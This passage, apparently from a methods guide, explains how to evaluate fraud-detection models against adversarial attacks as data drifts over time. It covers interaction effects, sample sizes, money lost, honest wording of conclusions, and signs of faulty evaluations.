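Recall falls by 55 points, from 90% in January without an attack to 35% in December with one. Drift alone accounts for 20 points, since clean recall drops from 90% to 70%. The attack alone takes 22.5 points in January. Those two losses add up to 42.5 points, so the remaining 12.5 come from the interaction between drift and attack:

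interaction = clean (December) + robust (January) − clean (January) − robust (December)

= 70 + 67.5 − 90 − 35 = 12.5 points

The size of the interaction depends on what the researcher expects without one. If the attack success rate had stayed at 25%, December's robust recall would have been 52.5%, so the rise in attack success lowered it by 17.5 points. The 12.5-point figure is smaller because an attack with a constant success rate lowers recall by fewer points in December, when the model detects fewer frauds even without an attack. Publishing all four recall figures lets readers make either comparison.

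Attack success could have doubled almost entirely because frauds drifted closer to the threshold, so the doubling does not show that the attack became stronger. In the earlier model with bell-shaped fraud scores, January's figures correspond to an attack that lowers each score by 0.83 standard deviations. The same drop in December would give a robust recall of 38%, which is inside the interval for the measured 35%.

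If a team checks the top 100 payments each day and altered frauds fall out of the top 100, other payments take their place. The researcher should rank the payments again after the attack and separately count any frauds that the model catches only then. Without that separate count, robust recall won't equal clean recall × (1 − attack success rate).

The number of frauds an attack hides can be a poor guide to the money lost. If an attack hides ten frauds by cutting each from €900 to €90, all ten count towards the attack success rate, but the thieves get €900 instead of €9,000. Thieves who hide only a few large payments can take a lot of money even when the success rate is low. Reporting the money lost alongside recall covers both cases, as long as the loss is calculated from the altered amounts.

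Resampling whole cards instead of single payments would give confidence intervals that account for several frauds on the same card. Repeating the training with different random seeds, as *REPLICANT* did with ten, would also show how much the result depends on chance.

The evaluation reports AUT after the figures for each period, because AUT can hide differences between periods. The two malware detectors that Kan and colleagues tested had almost the same AUT for F1, but their yearly results differed.

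| Detector | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Last three months | All 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The linear model was ahead in the first year and the neural network in the second. Both were doing badly at the end, which is not apparent from either model's overall figure.

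The worst period therefore belongs in the report too, but some bad months happen by chance. Suppose a model's true robust recall is 60% in every month and each month has 100 frauds. The monthly figures would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and the lowest of twelve would be about 52% on average, so a worst month of 52% would not be evidence of drift.

### How many frauds does each period need?

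The attack success rate counts only detected frauds, so those determine the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ between two periods, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each period needs

n = (1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a rise from 30% to 40%, n is about 356 detected frauds per period. A model with 90% clean recall needs about 396 frauds to supply them, and one with 70% needs about 509. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 509 frauds means roughly 255,000 payments in each period.

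The 2013 sample has only 492 frauds across training and testing, and the test set that Fok and colleagues used appears to contain 93 detected frauds. Comparing two periods with 93 frauds each would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, but would often miss a smaller one. Even the simulated Sparkov data, with 258 to 592 frauds a month, would have too few in the quieter months. A researcher could combine those months into two-month periods, but would then see changes less precisely.

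Comparing two attacks or two models within one period takes fewer frauds, because both are tested on the same ones. Suppose the refitted attack alone hides 15% of detected frauds, and the old attack alone hides 5%. About 155 detected frauds would then give the same 80% chance of telling the two apart, even though their success rates could again be 40% and 30%. A study with limited data can therefore compare defences more reliably than it can measure change over time.

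### What to do with only a short dataset

A researcher who has only the 2013 sample can still run a useful test:

- Train on the earlier payments, test on the later ones, and fit all preprocessing on the earlier part.
- Keep the real share of fraud and set the threshold with an alert budget.
- Try at least two different kinds of attack at several strengths, plus random changes of the same size.
- Publish the three counts for frauds, with intervals.
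- Repeat the test on a newer dataset, without merging the two.

The last item follows the advice of Arp and colleagues to supplement well-known datasets with more recent data. If the frauds in the 2013 file were spread evenly over its two days, a test on the second day would include about 246 frauds. If the model caught 80% of them without an attack, an attack success rate of 30% would have a confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. The file covers too little time to allow for a realistic delay before labels arrive, so the researcher has to state that the model learned from labels a bank would not yet have had.

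The conclusion should use the past tense and name the data, such as "In a test on about 100 frauds from September 2013, moving every input by 2.2 cut the recall of one logistic regression from 92% to 56%." It should not say that banks' models are vulnerable or that the attack would work today. If the newer dataset gives a different result, the study can report the difference but can't conclude that robustness has changed over time, because the datasets probably differ in more than their dates.

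If a model withstands the attacks, the result also needs careful wording. Measured robustness is an upper bound, because a better attack could always lower it. The evaluation can support the claim that "these two attacks hid at most 5% of detected frauds", but not that "the model is robust".

A study with several test periods can describe how the model's performance changed between the first and last dates and give the range of changes seen, but it can't establish how the model will do next year.

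### Signs of a faulty evaluation

Many evaluation mistakes are visible in the published results. Most of the checks in this table come from Carlini and colleagues, and the last two follow from how attacks work.

| Result | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Success stops rising, well below 100%, as the allowed change grows | The attack has stalled |
| An attack prepared on a surrogate beats one with full access to the model | Gradient masking, or a badly run full-access attack |
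| Random changes work as well as designed ones | The designed attack is weak |
| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The attack stopped too early |
| The refitted attack does worse than the old one | The refit failed, since the attacker could have kept the old attack |
| The model detects more frauds under attack than without one | The researchers designed the attack against a different model |

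Two of these checks need care with fraud data. If a thief can change only the amount, shop and time, attack success can level off even when the code is correct, because the hidden features may be enough to reveal the fraud. To test for this, a researcher can temporarily let the attack change every input without limit. If success still doesn't approach 100%, the attack code is probably at fault. Random changes can also do nearly as well as designed ones when a model has aged badly, as they did against the older malware detectors in *REPLICANT*. The comparison with random changes therefore works best in the first test period.

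An evaluation can also show flaws before any attack is run. Hayat and Magnier found a paper on the 2013 sample that reduced the dataset to 984 payments without explaining how. That is twice the sample's 492 frauds, so half of the payments were probably frauds, and the reported precision of 93% would not hold at the real fraud rate. They also list studies that don't state whether they balanced the data before or after splitting it, so readers can't rule out leakage.

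An apparent contradiction between metrics is worth checking but isn't proof of an error. Hayat and Magnier call an AUC of 1 incompatible with an F1 of 0.92 in one of the papers. That paper also reports recall of 1 and precision of 0.855. A model that ranks every fraud above every genuine payment would produce these figures if its threshold were slightly too low. Publishing the threshold and the four counts in the confusion matrix would let readers quickly check whether this is the explanation.
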